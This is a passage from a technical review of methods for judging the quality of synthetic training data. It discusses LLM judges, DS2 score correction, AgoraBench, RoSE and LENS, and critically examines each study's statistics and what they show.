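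### Estimating a judge's errors without correct answers

DS2 assumes that samples with similar embeddings deserve the same mark, so if a judge marks near-identical samples differently, at least one mark is wrong. GPT-4o-mini, for example, gave a 1 to a correct calculation of 15% of 100, but a 3 to correct calculations of 15% of 500 and 50% of 300. DS2 counts such disagreements over the whole pool to work out how often the judge errs and in which direction.

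The calculation is easiest to follow with only two marks, good and bad. Let p be the share of samples that are truly good, a the probability that the judge marks a good sample as good, and b the probability that it marks a bad sample as good. For a sample and its two nearest neighbours:

P(first marked good) = p·a + (1 − p)·b

P(first two marked good) = p·a² + (1 − p)·b²

P(all three marked good) = p·a³ + (1 − p)·b³

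If p is 0.6, a is 0.9 and b is 0.3, the three shares come to 0.66, 0.522 and 0.448. A developer works in the other direction, finding the three shares on the left by counting and then solving for the three unknowns on the right, which is possible as long as the judge does better than chance. If the first share is 0.66, a judge that never erred would also produce 0.66 for the other two, while one that marked at random would produce 0.44 and 0.29.

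With six possible scores, the unknowns include a six-by-six table of probabilities that a sample deserving one score receives another. By this estimate, most of GPT-4o-mini's errors were off by one point, while Llama and Mistral made more and larger errors.

The table shows how many marks are wrong but not which ones. In the two-mark example, 0.66 of the samples are marked good, including 0.12 that are really bad, so 18% of the "good" marks are wrong. DS2 therefore takes the 18% of "good" samples that agree least with their neighbours and changes their marks to match. An extra step limits the number of changes, because the many 3s in the pool would otherwise cause DS2 to lower the rare 5s.

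The equations also assume that the judge's mistakes on neighbouring samples are independent, which is doubtful. DS2 detects inconsistent scores, so it misses any error that the judge makes consistently. If a judge has never learned that poor kidney function rules out metformin, it will give three similar metformin answers the same wrong 5, and DS2 will count this as perfect agreement. DS2 can also undo a correct score. If the judge correctly gave a 1 to the one sample about a patient with an eGFR of 24, among many about patients with healthy kidneys, DS2 might well raise that score to match the neighbours. The researchers concede that a single word can reverse a text's meaning, but reply that their scores also cover rarity and informativeness, and that averaging over the whole pool reduces the effect of a few bad neighbourhoods.

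Some of DS2's corrections are clearly right. Llama gave a 5 to a restaurant description with an invented price range, and DS2 lowered the score to 1. Other corrections lowered a 5 to a 1 or a 0 even though the answer was right, such as one that identified a French sentence as French. Those low scores may still be fair for rarity or complexity, but a developer would be wrong to read them as scores for correctness.

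To test the effect on training, the researchers fine-tuned three student models on 10,000 samples each. They chose the highest-scored samples first and broke ties by taking the samples farthest from their neighbours. The table gives average results on five tests of general knowledge, truthfulness, mathematics, reasoning and multilingual question answering. Each arrow leads from the result with the judge's original scores to the result with corrected scores.

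| Student | Random 10,000 | All 300,000 | Llama's marks | GPT-4o-mini's marks | Mistral's marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.4 | 57.7 | 59.2 → 60.2 | 60.2 → 61.4 | 60.7 → 61.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.3 | 50.6 | 50.0 → 51.1 | 51.5 → 52.0 | 51.4 → 51.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.8 | 38.0 | 35.5 → 37.4 | 36.1 → 36.6 | 37.7 → 38.0 |

Correction raised eight of the nine averages and left one unchanged, with a mean gain of 0.8 points. When the researchers used corrected marks in two older selection methods, AlpaGasus and DEITA, ten of twelve averages rose and two fell. The gains are fairly consistent but small enough that a different random seed could reverse some of them. The mathematics test had only 200 questions, so each question is worth half a point. Results on individual tests also changed a lot. For the Llama 3.1 student with Llama's marks, correction lowered the truthfulness result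 from 50.2 to 45.4 and raised the multilingual result from 61.7 to 67.9.

The gains over random selection are larger for the Llama 3.1 student, at 2.8 to 4.0 points after correction, but they have several possible causes. DS2 favours unusual samples as well as highly rated ones. It also drew 60% to 70% of its selection from WizardLM, which makes up only a third of the pool. WizardLM's answers are about thirteen times as long as those in Flan v2, which is equally large. Length alone doesn't explain the gains, because picking the longest samples gave an average of 57.2 on the four tests other than the multilingual one, compared with 56.5 for random samples and 60.2 for DS2 with GPT-4o-mini. The longest samples did very badly on the multilingual test.

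DS2 also beat LIMA, a set of 1,000 samples chosen by people, when it used GPT-4o-mini's marks to select the same number. The Llama 3.1 student averaged 54.8 with DS2's samples and 50.2 with LIMA. Nearly all of that lead comes from the multilingual test, where the scores were 60.5 and 38.3. With Llama's marks, DS2 averaged 49.3, slightly below LIMA.

### What the judge knows and what the rubric must add

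A model's accuracy can be checked more directly when the errors in the data are already known. *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?* (Shrestha, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with a simple rule on each of two online shopping tasks.

The first task was to decide whether listings from two shops describe the same product. The rule divides the number of words that two product names share by the number of distinct words in both, and a score of 0.2 or above counts as a match. For example, "Sony Bravia 40 inch TV" and "Sony Bravia TV 40 black" share four words out of six, which gives 0.67. On 2,194 pairs, half of them true matches, the rule had an F1 of 0.950 and the model 0.948. The task was easy because Shrestha made the non-matching pairs by combining products at random, and few of those pairs have similar names. Shrestha also appears to have chosen the threshold on the same pairs, which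 slightly favours the rule.

The two methods mostly made different mistakes. Only the model was right on 64 pairs, only the rule was right on 67, and both were wrong on 41. The model did better with abbreviated names, and the rule did better when two listings shared an exact model number but little else.

In the second task, Shrestha took 500 Amazon listings and replaced the manufacturer's name in about half of them with another real one. The rule flagged any listing whose title did not contain the listed manufacturer's name. It caught every wrong label, but a little over 40% of its flags were false alarms, and its F1 was 0.721. Flagging all 500 listings would have given an F1 of about 0.66. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.833 because it had learned in training that Zone Labs makes ZoneAlarm and that SYMC is Symantec's stock-market abbreviation. Most of its errors were on small publishers, where it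 accepted false names as plausible. A larger or newer model would probably recognise more of these publishers. However, random swaps produce fairly obvious errors, and labels that confuse two companies making similar software would be harder to catch.

GPT-4o-mini had overlooked matching model numbers, so Shrestha added an instruction to prioritize them and two worked examples to the prompt. In a test on 67 pairs that the model had got wrong and 50 others, the new prompt corrected 28 errors and introduced one. But on all 2,194 pairs, F1 fell from 0.948 to 0.914 because the model now rejected more true matches. Even correct domain knowledge in a prompt can therefore worsen results, and a test made up mostly of known failures will not reveal this.

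Running the judge several times doesn't remove the need to check its answers against correct labels. On 200 matching pairs, GPT-4o-mini's answers agreed 99.7% of the time over five runs, and a majority vote raised F1 only from 0.969 to 0.974. Most of its errors were the same in every run.

Detailed instructions often do little to improve a model's scoring of general writing. Murugadoss and colleagues found that a full rubric barely improved GPT-4-Turbo's agreement with people. Averaged over several judges, replacing a generic prompt with a full rubric raised the correlation with human marks from 0.345 to 0.376 for news summaries and from 0.421 to 0.426 for conversations. The gains were larger for one collection of stories (0.193 to 0.340) and for worked reasoning problems (0.294 to 0.392). The criteria for these two included some whose names alone leave room for interpretation, such as surprise,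 an unusual criterion for stories, and specific reasoning faults like a missing step.

Perplexity reached 0.408 on the news summaries without any prompt, better than the full rubric. Some of a judge's agreement with people on such texts may therefore come from a preference for familiar-sounding prose, and that preference would help little in checking a drug dose.

Experts and model judges can also work from the same detailed rubrics. *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLLUX, a set of 2,100 Russian prompts that specialists wrote for 35 kinds of task. Panels of experts marked seven language models' answers on up to 66 criteria, mostly on a scale from 0 to 2. This took over 24,000 hours and cost about $262,000, which explains why such comparisons are rare. The texts are chatbot answers rather than training samples, but the marking task is the same.

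On task types that POLLUX's own judges had not been trained on, GPT-4o's marks had a Spearman correlation of 0.674 with the experts' marks. The correlation was 0.647 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and 0.627 for a 32-billion-parameter judge that the researchers had trained on DeepSeek-R1's marks. It was 0.019 for M-Prometheus-14B, a model built specifically for judging. That model's average mark was 3.46 on a scale that mostly ends at 2, so it was evidently not following the rubric.

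Even with a correlation of 0.67 on individual marks, judges can still rank whole collections poorly, and a developer choosing between generators needs that ranking. The experts' average marks put T-pro, a Russian model, sixth of the seven, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both put it first. The Spearman correlation between either judge's averages and the experts' is only 0.36 across the seven models, but 0.89 without T-pro. The judges may have missed errors in the Russian. The experts gave T-pro 1.30 out of 2 for freedom from such errors, and gave 1.85 to YandexGPT, which both judges ranked last.

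### When neither is enough

The accuracy of the POLLUX judges varied by task. GPT-4o's marks differed from the experts' by 0.13 points on average for summaries and 0.15 for explanations of concepts, but by 0.46 for science and mathematics exercises and 0.53 for writing code. DeepSeek-R1 did better on code, at 0.40, and about the same on the exercises, at 0.45. The judges already had the experts' rubrics, which listed what to look for, such as a correct solution, but to apply them a judge has to solve the problem itself or trace what the program does. Newer models are far better at both, but running a program against tests is still a more direct way to check whether it works.

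In other cases the judge lacks a fact it needs, however skilled it is. *Towards Synthesizing Normative Data for Cognitive Assessments* (Yan, Chotkowski et al., 2025) used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to imitate people taking a test for dementia, in which they describe a drawing of a kitchen where a boy reaches for cookies and a sink overflows. The imagined speakers were healthy, had mild cognitive impairment or had Alzheimer's disease. Two people marked 30 of the descriptions, and an LLM judge then rated how natural the speech was on a scale from 1 to 4.

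The judge's marks correlated with those of the two annotators at 0.448 and 0.392. The annotators correlated with each other at 0.660, so Yan and colleagues overstate the judge's agreement when they call it comparable. Disagreement between annotators limits how closely any judge can match them. If both annotators measure the same quality with independent errors of similar size, even a perfect judge would correlate with each of them at only √0.66, or 0.81. Dividing the judge's average correlation of 0.42 by 0.81 gives an estimated correlation with the true quality of about 0.52. These figures are rough, because with 30 descriptions the 95% confidence interval for 0.448 runs from about 0.10 to 0.70.

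The judge was also more lenient than the annotators, with an average mark of 3.4 against their 2.4 and 2.8. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were lenient in POLLUX too, at 1.68 and 1.84 against the experts' 1.40. If a developer keeps every sample above a fixed mark, a lenient judge will pass many that an expert would reject. Leniency matters less when the developer keeps the best tenth, because raising every mark equally doesn't change the order.

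The rubric for the dementia test penalises mentions of objects that would not appear in a typical test picture, but the prompt template includes only the question and the response, not the drawing. Some of GPT-4o's descriptions mentioned a swing and a man mowing grass, neither of which is in the drawing. If the judge never received the picture, it could not check for such errors. The template also omits the speaker's intended diagnosis, so fluent speech could score well even if the speaker was supposed to have severe Alzheimer's. Adding the picture and the diagnosis to the prompt would help more than a longer rubric.

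The same applies to events after a judge's training. One example in the DS2 paper pairs a question about where a gunshot injured Donald Trump in 2024 with an answer denying that it happened. GPT-4 gave this a 5, and a human gave it a 1. A judge with access to a search engine could have found the mistake.

### Why an accurate score may not help training

Few medical researchers rely on LLM judges. In *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models*, Rao, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined 59 biomedical studies published between 2020 and April 2025. Only eight used a language model for evaluation, and 16 used intrinsic metrics. The review's text gives the share of studies with human assessment as 44.1%, but its table marks 33 studies (55.9%) as involving people and the other 44.1% as not involving them.

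The eight studies had no common standard. In one, GPT-4 decided whether the source text supported a response, contradicted it or contained too little information to tell. In another, it chose one of four labels, from "Unacceptable" to "Excellent". Most of the 59 studies relied on downstream tasks, such as classifying patients' records. Such a test can show that a dataset is useful without showing that its contents are true. An expert can check whether they are true, but that may not show whether the dataset is useful.

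The dementia study included both kinds of test. Yan and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the speaker's diagnosis from the embedding of a description. They measured performance by AUC, which is roughly the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one diagnostic group above a random member of another, so 0.5 is chance. Classifiers trained on real speech reached 0.78 on other real speech. Those trained on descriptions that GPT-4o generated from a detailed prompt reached 0.88 on similar synthetic speech but only 0.57 on real speech. With a minimal prompt, the figures were 0.97 and 0.54.

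The synthetic speakers evidently differed from one another in ways that real patients do not. A judge that reads one description at a time can't detect this, even if it scores naturalness perfectly, because each description may sound like something a person would say. The fault is in how the descriptions relate to the diagnoses, and finding it requires comparing many synthetic samples with real ones.

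A correct sample with the right label may still not improve the student model. For example, a worked answer for 15% of 100 deserves full marks for correctness, but it won't help a student that can already calculate percentages. Correctness scores also don't measure how varied the samples are. Accuracy doesn't guarantee good training results in specialised fields either. Liang and colleagues found that intrinsic metrics only weakly predicted training results in finance and law.

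The DS2 experiments offer some evidence that more accurate scores don't always produce a better student. GPT-4o-mini was the most consistent of the three judges, giving 81% of samples a score within one point, on average, of their two nearest neighbours' scores, compared with 70% for Mistral and 58% for Llama. Before correction, scores from Llama, the least consistent judge, produced the worst student in all three rows of the table, but Mistral's scores produced a better student than GPT-4o-mini's in two of them. The differences are small, and consistency is only a proxy for accuracy.

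Distance from neighbouring samples is a cleaner case because a computer can calculate it exactly, without a judge. DS2 trained a smaller student, Llama 3.2 3B, on either the 10,000 most unusual samples in each dataset by this measure or the 10,000 least unusual. The unusual samples gave a higher average score when they came from Flan v2 (46.3 against 43.9), but a lower one when they came from WizardLM (42.4 against 43.5) or Stanford Alpaca (41.7 against 44.0).

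## Comparing the data that different language models generate

Researchers have studied which scores predict training results by having several language models write data for the same purpose, training a student model on each dataset, and comparing the results. *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators* (Kim, Suk et al., 2024) introduced AgoraBench, an early large benchmark of this kind. Its six generators are GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

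The generators produced data for mathematics, code and instruction following (general requests to a chat assistant). In each domain they used three methods: writing new questions with answers, answering existing questions, and improving existing pairs of questions and answers. This gave nine settings and 54 datasets of 10,000 samples each. Within a setting, every generator received the same prompt and starting material. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on each unfiltered dataset and tested each trained model on two benchmarks from the same domain.

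Benchmark scores aren't comparable across domains, so the researchers converted them to Performance Gap Recovered (PGR):

PGR = 100 × (student's score − base model's score) / (reference model's score − base model's score)

The base model is Llama-3.1-8B before the extra training. The reference is Meta's instruction-tuned version, trained on over ten million examples. If the base model scores 40, the student 46 and the reference 60, the student has recovered 6 of the 20 points between the base model and the reference, so PGR is 30%. A negative value means the data made the model worse, and a value above 100% means the student beat Meta's version.

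Dividing by the gap also magnifies noise. One benchmark point gained by chance adds 5 to PGR when the gap is 20 points, and 20 when the gap is 5 points. Kim and colleagues list only one random seed for training, so the size of this noise is unknown.

GPT-4o was the best generator overall, with an average PGR of 29.5%. Stronger models did not always write better data. The largest Llama scored far higher than the smallest on the benchmarks themselves (75.0 against 50.2), but its data had a lower average PGR (11.3% against 15.9%). The results for new coding problems show that ratings from an LLM judge, in this case GPT-4o using a scale of 1 to 5, could be just as misleading as the generator's own benchmark scores.

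| Generator | Difficulty of questions | Quality of answers | PGR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.48 | 3.95 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.42 | 3.96 | 41.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.03 | 4.03 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.50 | 3.74 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.45 | 3.59 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.52 | 2.51 | 55.7 |

Claude's data had the highest rating on both attributes. The judge rated the smallest Llama's answers by far the worst, but that model's data recovered more than twice as much of the gap as Claude's did.

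### What the 93.4% measures

Kim and colleagues computed eight intrinsic metrics for every dataset. GPT-4o and Prometheus 2, an open model built for judging, each rated the quality of the answers and the difficulty of the questions. A reward model also scored the answers, and their perplexity was measured under the untrained student model. The last two metrics were the embedding diversity of the questions and of the answers. For the analysis, the researchers added a ninth variable, the generator's own benchmark performance.

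They then applied principal component analysis, which replaces a set of overlapping measurements with a few weighted sums, called components. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most across the datasets, and each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. If two judges rate the same datasets, and their ratings have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the first component is in effect the average of the two ratings. It covers (1 + 0.9)/2, or 95%, of their combined variance, and the difference between the judges accounts for the other 5%.

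The 95% covered by the first component measures only how much the two judges' ratings overlap. The calculation doesn't use the students' test results, so replacing them with random numbers would not change the figure.

In AgoraBench, the first five principal components cover 93.4% of the variance in the nine metrics, though Kim and colleagues present this as the share of the variance in PGR that the metrics explain. If the metrics were uncorrelated and had equal variance, five components would cover only 56%, so the nine overlap a good deal. Some of the overlap comes from the study's design, because when the generators answer existing questions, all six datasets contain the same questions and so have identical scores for difficulty and question diversity.

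The researchers fitted a regression of PGR on the five components. Its R-squared was 0.325, meaning that it accounted for about a third of the variance in PGR across the 54 datasets. Five columns of random numbers would reach about 0.09 on average with that many datasets, so the components are probably related to PGR to some extent.

The metrics may be even less useful for choosing a generator than 0.325 suggests. PGR varies greatly by setting, averaging 44% across the six datasets of new coding problems and 3% across the six of improved mathematics samples. Predicting each dataset's PGR from the average of its setting alone would give an R-squared of 0.55, but it would not help in choosing a generator, because all six datasets in a setting would get the same prediction. The metrics also differ between settings, so part of the regression's fit may come from differences between mathematics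 and code rather than between generators.

The component loadings do not show which metric predicts improvement either. A loading is the weight of a metric in a component. Kim and colleagues averaged the size of each metric's loadings over all components, got averages between 0.189 and 0.256, and concluded that all the metrics contribute about equally to PGR. But the loadings, like the components, are calculated from the metrics alone, so a metric could have the largest loading in the first component even if the student models' results depended only on the third.

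The averages are also similar partly because of how they are calculated. With nine metrics and nine components in the usual scaling, the squares of each metric's loadings add up to 1, so its average absolute loading must lie between 0.11 and 0.33, whatever the data. A direct way to test whether each metric predicts PGR would be to correlate the two.

### Correlations for single metrics

AgoraBench's appendix doesn't include such correlations, but it lists the average ratings of every dataset. The Spearman correlations below, calculated from those ratings, compare how the six generators rank in each setting by GPT-4o's rating of their answers and by PGR.

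| Domain | New questions and answers | Answers to existing questions | Improved samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Code | −0.31 | −0.17 | 0.20 |
| Instruction following | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The nine correlations average 0.50. With six generators, a correlation must reach 0.89 to be significant, and only one does. The nine tests are also not independent, because they all use the same six generators. Still, the results clearly differ by domain, with GPT-4o's ratings tracking students' results in mathematics and instruction following but not in code. Prometheus 2 shows a milder version of this pattern, with averages of 0.68 for mathematics, 0.31 for code and 0.84 for instruction following. A preference by GPT-4o for its own answers is therefore unlikely to fully explain the pattern. The result for instruction following is somewhat suspect, because language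 models also grade its two benchmarks and may favor the same kinds of answers as the judge.

Difficulty ratings did worse. For new questions, GPT-4o's ratings had correlations of −0.60 in mathematics, −0.37 in code and 0.14 in instruction following. The judge rated Claude's questions as the hardest in all three domains, but Claude's data did not produce the best student in any of them. The reward model is harder to assess because GPT-4o-mini's scores for two of the three methods appear to be swapped in the appendix.

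A developer who always chose the generator whose answers GPT-4o rated highest would have picked the best one in four of the nine settings. The average PGR would have been 27%, compared with 19% for a random choice and 36% for a perfect one. Most of the shortfall from a perfect choice comes from code. Using GPT-4o's data in every setting would have given a slightly higher average, just under 30%, though a developer could not have known this beforehand.

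Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026), in *Polyglot Teachers*, repeated this kind of study with ten generators in six languages. They trained OLMo 3 7B on about 10,500 samples per generator and language, and generated each dataset three times. Four components explained 93.3% of the variance in their intrinsic metrics. Their regression predicted PGR with an R-squared of 0.664 on held-out results.

This is a better test than AgoraBench's, but it has two weaknesses. First, the three versions of a dataset have much in common, and the researchers do not report keeping them together when they split the results for fitting and testing the formula. If one version was used for fitting and another for testing, the test was too easy. Second, the results depend more on the language than on the generator. Students recovered on average 250% of the gap in German and −82% in Arabic, and language alone accounts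 for 72% of the variance in the 60 averaged results.

The judge in this study was M-Prometheus-14B, whose scores had almost no correlation with the experts' scores in POLLUX. Within single languages, the Spearman correlation between its ratings and PGR was 0.84 for Spanish, 0.54 for Japanese, 0.53 for German, 0.04 for Indonesian and −0.22 for Arabic. The correlation for Czech is uninformative because seven of the ten generators had the same PGR to three decimal places. In Arabic, the judge gave its highest rating to data from Command A, which produced the worst student. The only Arabic data that produced a student better than the base model came from IBM's Granite 4.0 and had the second-lowest rating.

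### Testing each generator on the others' data

*RoSE* (Cegin, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) replaced ratings with a small amount of training. The method, Round-robin Synthetic data Evaluation, is for developers who need a classifier in a language with no labelled test set. Each candidate generator produces labelled samples. The developer trains a small model on one generator's samples and tests it on samples from each of the others. The generator's RoSE score is the mean of those results. If the model trained on generator A's data scores 70, 74 and 66 on data from B, C and D, A's RoSE score is 70. The developer computes this score for every candidate and picks the generator with the highest.

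RoSE is based on the idea that a model trained on data covering only a narrow part of a task will perform badly on other generators' samples. If a generator's negative reviews are all furious complaints, a model trained on them will probably miss the mild disappointment in another generator's reviews. But RoSE cannot detect a mistake that all the generators make, and if only one generator avoids a mistake, RoSE may penalise that generator.

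Cegin and colleagues tested RoSE on three tasks: recognising what a user wants from a virtual assistant, identifying a text's topic, and telling positive from negative sentiment. They used 11 languages, including English, German, Welsh and Telugu, and six generators from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Magistral families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each generator wrote 100 samples per label after seeing 10 human-written examples. The researchers trained the student, a small multilingual encoder called XLM-R, ten times on each dataset. They then used human-labelled data to determine which generator was actually best.

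RoSE picked the best generator in 20 of the 33 combinations of task and language. Choosing the largest model did so in 12, and no intrinsic metric did so in more than 7. A random choice would be right in five or six. When RoSE picked the wrong generator, the loss in F1 was usually small. Over all combinations, students trained on data from the generator it picked had an F1 0.76 points below the best available, compared with 2.52 points for choosing the largest model. The largest model was sometimes a very poor choice. For sentiment in Telugu, its data gave an F1 of 53.3, while data from Gemma 3 27B gave 75.6.

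The mean Pearson correlation between RoSE scores and F1 on human data was about 0.6. It was weak, unstable or negative for the intrinsic metrics that RoSE beat:

- average cosine distance between samples with the same label
- the share of distinct two-word runs
- type-token ratio
- the entropy of the token distribution, another measure of vocabulary variety
- the silhouette score, which measures how well the embeddings group by label
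- the number of valid samples left after the generator reviewed its own output

None of these is an LLM judge that rates samples against a rubric. The last one comes closest because a language model decides which samples to discard, but it produces only a count, and each generator filters its own samples. The experiment therefore shows that simple measures of diversity are poor guides for these tasks, but not whether a good judge would have matched RoSE.

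RoSE requires training, so it is not an intrinsic metric, and it needed the most compute of the methods compared. It also depends on the human examples in the prompts. When Cegin and colleagues removed these examples, students' F1 on human data fell by 8.45 points on average, and three of the other metrics chose generators better than RoSE did. They suggest that the examples make the synthetic test sets resemble human data. Without that resemblance, a high score shows only that a generator's data are similar to other synthetic data.

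### From whole datasets to single samples

To filter a dataset, a developer needs to know which of its samples are better, and comparing generators does not measure that. A generator's data may get high ratings and produce a good student only because its style suits the student and the judge happens to rate that style highly. In that case, the generator's highest-rated samples may be no more useful than the rest.

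Ratings that fail to rank generators may still be useful within one dataset. In the coding example, Claude's questions differed from the smallest Llama's in difficulty and probably in many other ways. Comparing only Claude's samples with each other would remove many of these differences, so the ratings might work better.

In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested the same metrics for comparing generators and for choosing individual solutions. Eleven generators, including DeepSeek-R1 and several Qwen models, solved the same 5,000 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. The researchers trained five student models on each generator's solutions and correlated each metric with the results. In a second experiment, they pooled three solutions per generator and used each metric to choose one of the 33 candidates for each problem,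 so every student trained on the same problems and the same number of solutions.

The judge, Qwen-3-32B, scored each solution from 0 to 1 based on accuracy, logic, completeness, efficiency and presentation. The rule-based measure combined length with the frequency of words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore". The table gives Spearman correlations averaged over the five students, without their signs. The last column is the students' average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks in the second experiment.

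| Metric | Correlation across generators | Accuracy after choosing single solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | n/a | 44.0 |
| Length | 0.53 | 44.5 |
| Average surprisal | 0.49 | 45.1 |
| Rule-based measure | 0.65 | 47.8 |
| LLM judge | 0.52 | 48.5 |
| Rank-Surprisal Ratio | 0.86 | 51.3 |

Length and the judge ranked generators about equally well. For choosing single solutions, length was hardly better than chance, while using the judge gained 4.5 points. The rule-based measure ranked generators better than the judge did but was slightly worse at choosing solutions. A metric's correlation across generators therefore does not reliably predict how well it will filter samples.

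The correlations also depend heavily on a few bad datasets. Two GPT-OSS models and Phi-4 wrote much shorter solutions than the others and produced the three worst students for four of the five base models. For one of those four, Qwen-2.5-7B, the judge's correlation is 0.46 across all eleven generators and about zero without these three. The judge rated Qwen-3-235B's data highest, but it produced the worst student of the remaining eight.

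The best metric, the Rank-Surprisal Ratio, is calculated from the student's predictions before training. Each token of a solution has a surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives it) and a rank among all possible next tokens. The metric divides the sum of the ranks, each capped at 100, by the sum of the surprisals, and lower is better. A token with a probability of 0.05 that ranks second has a surprisal of 3.0, so its ratio is 2/3.0, or 0.67. The ratio is much higher for a top-ranked token with a probability of 0.9 (9.5) and for a token with a probability of 0.0001 and a rank of 500, capped at 100 (10.9). The metric thus favours solutions that the student is unlikely to generate but whose tokens still rank high among its predictions.

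Its correlation for Qwen-2.5-7B stays above 0.8 without the three weak generators. The average of 0.86 may be somewhat too high, because it falls to 0.70 with a cap of 50 instead of 100, and Yang and colleagues don't report using separate data to choose the cap. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) also scores generators for a particular student, using the gradients (the changes to the student's parameters that the data would cause). That score had a correlation of 0.59 in Yang and colleagues' comparison.

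Choosing among 33 solutions still doesn't fully test whether a metric can identify good samples, because the metric can also succeed by favouring a good generator. Of the solutions that the Rank-Surprisal Ratio selected for Qwen-2.5-7B, 56% came from QwQ-32B. The five students averaged 50.1% when trained on QwQ-32B's solutions alone, which is higher than their average with the judge's selection from all eleven generators and only 1.2 points below their average with the best metric's selection.

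## Ranking synthetic datasets made for the same task

AgoraBench and RoSE gave several generators the same prompts and compared the resulting data. Developers also rewrite the prompts, adding guidelines, examples or background facts, and can end up with dozens of candidate datasets for one task. Chen and Zhong study how to rank these candidates by how well a model trained on each would perform on real data. In their version of the problem, Synthetic Dataset Quality Estimation (SynQuE), the developer must rank the candidates without training a model on them, which RoSE requires. The developer also has only a small sample of unlabelled real inputs, such as questions that staff have typed into a database tool.

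They compare five metrics. Mean distance to medoids measures how widely the synthetic samples are spread, without comparing them to real ones. Proxy-A-Distance, MMD and MAUVE compare embeddings of synthetic and real samples, and a smaller difference counts as better. They introduce the fifth metric, LENS (LLM-Evaluated Normalized Score), which uses language models instead of embeddings.

None of the five metrics uses the synthetic labels. In the database task, they use the questions but not the queries meant to answer them. For some prompts, the researchers ran the generated queries and discarded those that failed, but a query can run without errors and still return the wrong rows.

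### How LENS scores a dataset

LENS, like Proxy-A-Distance, assumes that synthetic samples are probably good if a classifier can't tell them from real ones. Its classifier is an LLM judge with a written rubric. The judge reads the samples themselves, which might help with inputs too long for a single vector to represent well, such as a web page together with a record of earlier clicks.

A reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or o4-mini, writes the rubric. It reads equal numbers of real and synthetic samples and lists what they have in common and how each set differs from the other. According to one rubric for financial headlines, the synthetic ones always named an analyst and followed a fixed pattern of analyst, action, stock and reason. The real ones included social-media comments, trading jargon and news unrelated to finance.

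A second model, often a smaller one, then judges one sample at a time. It reads the rubric and rates how likely the sample is to come from a given dataset, from "very unlikely" (0) to "very likely" (4). Chen and Zhong identify three biases in these marks:

- Order bias: a model that describes how A differs from B may produce a quite different list from one that describes how B differs from A.
- Label bias: the judge may call a sample "very likely" to be real and also "very likely" to be synthetic.
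- Score bias: the judge may prefer one answer, such as "likely", whatever the sample.

To correct for these, the judge marks each sample four times. It rates how likely the sample is to be real and how likely it is to be synthetic, first with one list of differences and then with the other. The correction for score bias uses the judge's average marks on real samples as a baseline. In simplified form, with g for a mark and b for the matching baseline, the calculation for each list is:

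d = (g_real − b_real) − (g_synthetic − b_synthetic)

The sample's score is the mean of d over the two lists. Suppose the synthetic headline is "Morgan Stanley upgrades $AAPL on strong iPhone demand", and the marks are as follows.

| List of differences | Question | Mark | Average for real headlines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How synthetic differs from real | Is it real? | 2 | 2.8 | −0.8 |
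| How synthetic differs from real | Is it synthetic? | 4 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| How real differs from synthetic | Is it real? | 1 | 3.1 | −2.1 |
| How real differs from synthetic | Is it synthetic? | 3 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The values of d are −0.8 − 1.8 = −2.6 and −2.1 − 1.1 = −3.2, so the headline's score is their average, −2.9. A chattier synthetic headline might get 3 for "real" and 2 for "synthetic" with both lists. Its values of d are 0.4 and −0.2, for a score of 0.1, which is about what a typical real headline would get. A dataset containing only these two headlines would average −1.4. The full LENS score also includes the judge's errors on the real samples.

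Every candidate dataset has its own rubric. If the wording of one rubric makes the judge answer "likely" more often, that dataset's raw score goes up even if its samples are no more realistic. Subtracting the baseline removes much of this effect.

The correction can't make LENS sensitive to repetition, though, because the judge still sees one sample at a time.

### Four tasks

Chen and Zhong test the metrics on four tasks, two of which they divide into three parts.

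| Task | Candidate datasets | Student model | Real samples used for scoring | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 32 | XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees | 200 | 2,388 tweets |
| Text-to-SQL on three databases | 8 per database | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 30 | 60, 69 and 164 questions |
| Image classification with three sets of classes | 6 per set | ResNet-50, an image network | 100 | 150 images per set |
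| Web navigation on 13 sites | 5 per site | Qwen2.5-7B | 20 per site | 557 tasks |

For the sentiment task, four models from the Qwen and Llama families each wrote datasets of about 1,000 headlines, using eight kinds of prompt. In text-to-SQL, the student turns a question into a database query, and its answer is correct if the query returns the right result. Two generators, each using four kinds of prompt, produced the eight datasets for each database. Two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion made the images, using three kinds of prompt. In web navigation, the student has to complete tasks on a live website, such as finding a recipe.

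The real samples appear to come from the test data. If so, 30 of the 60 test questions on the app-store database were also used to score the datasets. The metrics never use the answers, but the rankings may be worse for a developer whose future questions differ from the collected ones.

The table gives Spearman correlations between each metric and the students' results, averaged over five draws of real samples. "LENS" here means the corrected version with Qwen2.5-32B as the judge. Each metric is signed so that a positive correlation is good.

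| Task | LENS | Proxy-A-Distance | MMD | Distance to medoids | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| SQL: computer students | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| SQL: app store | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| SQL: movies | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
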